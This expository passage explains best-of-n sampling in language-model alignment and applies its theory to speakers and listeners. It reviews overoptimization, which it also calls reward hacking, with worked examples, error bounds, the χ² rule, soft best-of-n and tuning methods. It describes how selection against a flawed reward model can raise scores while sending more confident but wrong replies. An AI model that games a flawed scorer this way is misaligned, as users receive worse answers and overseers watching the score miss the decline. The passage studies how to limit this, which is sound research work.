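Developers of general-purpose language models use the same procedure, under the name best-of-n sampling, to improve replies to users. A reward model scores n replies to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Alignment researchers have studied how much the reward model's mistakes reduce the true quality of replies, and which selection rules limit that reduction. Much of their mathematics also applies to a speaker that sends messages to a listener.

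### How the parts correspond

| Communicating agents | Language-model alignment |
|---|---|
| Frozen speaker | Reference model, which has usually learned from human-written examples |
| Pictures, or the conversation so far | Prompt |
| Listener model, learned reranker or value model | Reward model |
| Success with the real listener | True reward, the actual quality of the reply |
| Language drift | KL divergence from the reference model |

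The last row is the loosest match, because KL divergence doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Alignment researchers still try to limit the divergence, since a reward model learns from typical replies and becomes less reliable on unusual ones.

The two settings also differ in what the scores mean. A listener model that gives a message 0.97 is making a prediction, which researchers can check by playing the game many times. Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

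1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A))

A one-point gap means that people prefer the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. Adding ten points to every score wouldn't change the gaps, so a single score doesn't indicate how good a reply is.

Best-of-n sampling also usually covers a single reply, with no later turns to plan for. Like a fixed listener, the reward model has normally finished training before selection begins, so it doesn't develop a code with the reference model as a joint listener can.

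### Early comparisons with reinforcement learning

Sriraman and Block trace best-of-n sampling to Stiennon and colleagues, who used it in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020). WebGPT, a question-answering system that OpenAI described in 2021, also used it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimizes an imperfect score. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its preferences, so they could measure the "true" reward at any strength of optimization. As optimization increased, the true reward rose and then fell, while the imperfect score kept rising.

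Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) review several comparisons in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* and report that best-of-n often balances win rate and KL divergence better than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Win rate is how often a judge prefers the system's reply to another one. These comparisons hold the divergence equal, but not the compute used for each reply.

### How a rising score can hide worse replies

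The fall in true reward has a simple cause, which a small invented example can show. Suppose a model's replies to a prompt are of three kinds:

- 79% are ordinary, with a true quality of 0.5.
- 20% are good, with a true quality of 0.9.
- 1% are confident but wrong, with a true quality of 0.

The reward model scores the ordinary and good replies correctly but gives the wrong ones a score of 1.0, perhaps because people liked their confident tone. A wrong reply therefore wins whenever at least one of the n candidates is wrong. An ordinary reply wins only when all n are ordinary.

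| Candidates | Wrong replies sent | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Drawing more candidates, up to about ten, mainly replaces ordinary replies with good ones. Beyond that, wrong replies replace good ones. The score rises steadily throughout, so someone who monitored only the score would miss the decline. This is overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking.

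The reward model in this example is accurate by ordinary standards. It scores 99% of replies correctly and puts 98% of random pairs in the right order. But the system sends the highest-scoring of n replies, and as n grows, that reply is more likely to be one of the few that the reward model scores incorrectly.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. Similarly, the reward model has probably overrated the top-scoring reply.

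### How much harm an average error allows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how bad this can get. They measure the reward model's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error over the reference model's replies. In the example, ε is 0.1 because 1% of replies have an error of 1.

The earlier limit on selection gives a quick bound on the damage. Let w be the factor by which selection changes a reply's probability. This factor never exceeds n and averages 1 over the reference model's replies.

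1. The average error among the replies sent is the average of w × error over the reference model's replies.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(average of w²) × ε.
3. Since w never exceeds n, the average of w² is at most n times the average of w, which is n.
4. The average error among the replies sent is therefore at most √n × ε.

With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the limit is 1, the whole range of the scale. The actual error in the example is 0.63. The example is close to the worst case for 100 candidates because all the error is in the 1% of replies that selection among 100 is most likely to pick.

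The other source of loss is that the n candidates may not include a good reply. Huang and colleagues compare selection with a better distribution of replies that one would like to match, called the comparator. They measure how well the reference model covers the comparator's replies with a number C, where lower is better. For each reply drawn from the comparator, they calculate how many times more likely the comparator is to give it than the reference model is, and C is the average of these ratios. If 2% of the reference model's replies are good and the comparator picks at random from those, C is 50.

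For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee for best-of-n is

loss ≤ C / n + √n × ε

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both equal 0.1 at n = 100. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can always get the loss below a constant times √C × ε, where √C × ε is about 0.03 in this example. Best-of-n can't match that rate in general, even with the best choice of n. If the reward model's average squared error fell by a factor of 1,000, the upper bound on best-of-n's loss would fall by a factor of 10, while the lower bound for all methods would fall by a factor of about 32.

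Increasing n lets the system find more good replies, but it also makes selection favour rare, overrated ones more strongly.

However, well-tuned best-of-n matches the best possible rate when the largest ratio between a reply's probability under the comparator and under the reference model is close to the average ratio, C. The chance of missing what the comparator offers then falls exponentially with n. The two are close when replies are either right or wrong and the comparator picks at random among the right ones. In other cases, C can stay small even when the comparator makes a few replies much more likely. If 99% of the comparator's replies are twice as likely as under the reference model and 1% are 1,000 times as likely, C is only about 12, but the largest ratio is 1,000.

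### Separating the two jobs of n

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose penalizes the χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence), which grows much faster than KL divergence when a few replies become very likely. The rule gives each reply the weight

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is a cutoff chosen so that the weights average to 1. The system works in two steps:

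1. It draws n replies and uses their scores to find the cutoff λ.
2. It goes through a set of candidates and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight. It sends the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it sends one further reply without selection.

Replies below the cutoff have a weight of zero, so the system can send one only when it accepts no candidate and falls back on the extra reply. Above the cutoff, the weight grows linearly with the score, so an extremely high score gives only a moderate advantage. In the example with three kinds of reply, β = 0.05 gives a λ of about 0.67. Good replies then get a weight of 4.7 and wrong ones 6.7, so the system sends wrong replies 6.7% of the time. Once there are enough candidates to approximate these weights, drawing more doesn't increase that share.

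Huang and colleagues prove that this rule can reach the best possible rate, and that for a fixed β its guarantee holds however large n becomes. The best β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. The rule also needs more candidates than best-of-n. In the case above with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, it needs on the order of 300, compared with 100 for best-of-n.

They tested both methods on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH), using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model.

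| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 8,192 | GSM8K, χ² rule | MATH, best of 8,192 | MATH, χ² rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, selecting among 8,192 candidates gave worse answers to school problems than no selection, and the χ² rule prevented this. Most other differences are within the reported margins of about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 for MATH. The comparison also favours the χ² rule, because the researchers chose the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. As Sriraman and Block point out, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly matched or beat the χ² rule. Huang and colleagues expected small differences because these answers are either right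 or wrong.

### Finding the point where selection should stop

If n has an optimum, one could simply look for it. Khalaf and colleagues do this by plotting true quality against the percentile of the score. Let q(u) be the average true quality of replies at percentile u. Best-of-n then gives an average true quality of

∫ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

and the best n is where the derivative of this expression with respect to n is zero:

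∫ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is positive only above the percentile e^(−1/n). For n = 20 this is the 95th percentile, so drawing slightly more than 20 candidates moves probability from replies below that point to replies above it. This helps only if replies in roughly the top 5% are truly better than the ones they replace. In the three-kinds example, the derivative is zero at n = 10.4, which agrees with the peak in the table.

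Their method, HedgeTune, solves this equation using a sample of replies that have both a reward-model score and a true rating. Developers therefore need to collect true ratings once, perhaps from people or from a model too expensive to run every time.

As selection gets stronger, Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe the third outcome, overoptimization, as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, but their theorem also allows the other three.

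Even this statement is too broad, because the theorem covers any bounded true reward. Suppose replies are right if their score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. The accuracy of best-of-n would rise from 40% with one candidate to 61% with three, fall to 10% with 100, and rise again to 95% with 3,000. Its accuracy can change direction at most once if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. When this condition fails, a search for the best n might settle on three and miss the later improvement.

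In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 replies to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and true quality for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, well-tuned, partly random selection achieved about 10% more true reward than sending the top scorer. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which served as the truth, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each. In the runs where true reward rose and then fell, tuning recovered the peak. In others, the small model disagreed with the larger one so much that it was best not to select at all.

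### Why best-of-n can be both suboptimal and optimal

Sriraman and Block assess best-of-n more favourably. They judge it by win rate, here the probability that the selected reply is truly better than a fresh one from the reference model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error, roughly how often it ranks two random replies in the wrong order.

By this standard, and again ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss from best-of-n has two parts. One is n times the pairwise error, because selection can make a reply at most n times as likely. The other is the part of the comparator's distribution that selection among about n candidates cannot reproduce. Sriraman and Block prove that no method can in general improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

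This result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' because it concerns win rate, while theirs concerns average reward. Suppose an ordinary reply is worth 1 point, a decent one 2 and a brilliant one 100. If almost all the reference model's replies are ordinary, a system that always sends decent replies has nearly the same win rate as one that always sends brilliant replies, since both kinds beat ordinary replies every time, but its average reward is 98 points lower. The cases in which Huang and colleagues prove best-of-n suboptimal depend on large differences in reward among rare replies, and these differences hardly affect the win rate.

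A reward model can have a small pairwise error and a large squared error, or the reverse. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the order of the replies unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. If most replies are nearly equal in quality, tiny errors in the scores can put many pairs in the wrong order. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average reward when rewards have no upper limit.

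The two approaches agree when every reply either succeeds or fails. If the reference model succeeds with probability p and the selected replies succeed with probability q, the win rate is

1/2 + (q − p) / 2

so raising the win rate and raising the success rate are the same goal. For example, improving success from 75% to 85% gives a win rate of 55%. Both papers find well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal in this case.

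Neither paper argues for a very large n. In the three-kinds example, the win rate falls from 77% with 10 candidates to 33% with 100. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing N candidates, keeping the top-scoring fraction 1/M, and sending one of those at random. With N = 100 and M = 5, the system picks at random from the top 20. Apart from constants, N now affects the loss only through a 1/N term, so drawing more candidates never makes the guarantee worse. M still needs tuning because it now limits how hard the system selects. The rule is simpler than the χ² rule, which Sriraman and Block show can do much worse when the goal is win rate.

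### Soft best-of-n and the penalized optimum

Another way to limit overoptimization is to sometimes choose a lower-scoring candidate. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and sends one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(score / β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives a random candidate. CHAI, the negotiating bot, used the same formula to choose among its 25 combinations of sentence and price.

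With the four kite captions from earlier, which scored 0.97, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, soft best-of-n sends the highest-scoring one 97% of the time at β = 0.1 and 46% of the time at β = 0.5. Aminian and colleagues find that this softening reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. It also reduces the influence of a good scorer.

As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the ideal speaker trained with a KL penalty of weight β. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that at any finite n, soft best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference model is at most the ideal speaker's, so β limits the divergence however large n is.

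They also give a way to estimate the divergence from the scores alone. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities of sending each candidate in a batch, calculate

p₁ log(n p₁) + … + pₙ log(n pₙ)

For the kite captions at β = 0.5, this gives 0.10 nats. The average over many batches is an upper bound on the true divergence, and it exceeds the ideal speaker's divergence by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggested that the largest excess may be near 0.15 nats. The estimate is less useful when β is so small that the top candidate is nearly always chosen. It then approaches log n, which is 3.00 nats for 20 candidates, while the formula for ordinary best-of-n gives 2.05.

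Khalaf and colleagues' version, Best-of-Poisson, has only one setting. It draws 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number of candidates and sends the one with the highest score. If no two replies have the same score, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score percentile. It multiplies the probability of any reply by at most the average number of candidates, so the earlier limit on rare messages still holds on average.

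Ordinary best-of-n also approaches the penalized optimum for very long outputs. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this result to texts in which each word depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and the score is a sum of local scores. As the text gets longer, the KL divergence per word between best-of-n and the optimum goes to zero, though the total divergence may not. A 100-word text with an allowance of 0.1 nats per word requires e^10, or about 22,000, candidates.

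The next table applies the rules to the example with three kinds of reply. Every row except the first assumes so many candidates that chance no longer matters.

| Rule | Wrong replies sent | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, 10 candidates | 10% | 0.78 |
| Highest score | 100% | 0.00 |
| Soft best-of-n, β = 0.1 | 11% | 0.77 |
| χ² rule, β = 0.05 | 7% | 0.84 |
| Random choice from the top fifth | 5% | 0.86 |

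The last three rules stay useful with any number of candidates. Their order depends on the example and on settings that happen to suit it. If only 1% of replies were good, for instance, choosing at random from the top fifth would usually mean sending an ordinary one.

### What carries over to communicating agents

The bounds on error apply directly to a frozen speaker. If a listener model's predictions have a root-mean-square error of ε, the average error among the selected messages is at most √n × ε. But ε has to be measured on the speaker's own messages, by comparing the predictions with how the people who will receive those messages respond. Zhao and colleagues found that listener models can be much less reliable on a speaker model's messages than on human ones.

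The method for tuning n also applies to choosing messages. Researchers could have people respond to a sample of the speaker's messages, compare the results with the scorer's predictions at each percentile, and work out where selection stops helping. This is difficult because the sample would contain few of the highest-scoring messages. A sample of 500 contains only five from the top 1%, but the best of 100 candidates usually comes from that 1%.

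Choosing at random from the top 1/M of candidates could be especially useful against drift. If the system picks from the top 20 of 100 candidates, no message becomes more than five times as likely as before. A kind of garbled message with a probability of 0.1% could then make up at most 0.5% of what the listener receives, compared with 9.5% if the system always sent the top scorer. The best M depends on how often the speaker writes something useful. If only 2% of its messages work, a random choice from the top fifth would usually send one that doesn't, and M would have to be about 50.

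The task determines which theory of optimality applies. If each message in a reference game either works or fails, well-tuned best-of-n is hard to improve on under both theories. In a negotiation, the size of the gain matters too. A bot that usually gets slightly better deals than its rival could have a high win rate and still earn less overall because it misses a few very good ones. Average reward and squared error are more natural measures for such tasks.

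The near-equivalence between best-of-n sampling and the penalized optimum transfers less well, because it requires a score that is a sum over local pieces of text, and a listener's judgement of a caption is not such a sum.

The theory also gives no protection when the scorer and listener learn together. In the invented code where "boy" means the darker picture, the scorer predicts the joint listener almost perfectly, but people can only guess. If the scorer gives each caption a value near 0 or 1 while people succeed half the time, its error relative to people is about 0.5 for every caption. With four candidates, the limit √n × ε is already 1, so it guarantees nothing.

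Selecting at every turn of a conversation also weakens the guarantees, because the effects multiply. With five candidates at each of six turns, a conversation can become 5^6, or 15,625, times as likely. If ε measures the error in scoring whole conversations, the limit on the average error rises from 2.2 × ε for a single selection to 125 × ε. An agent could avoid this by selecting among complete conversations, but only if it could replay each one with the same partner.
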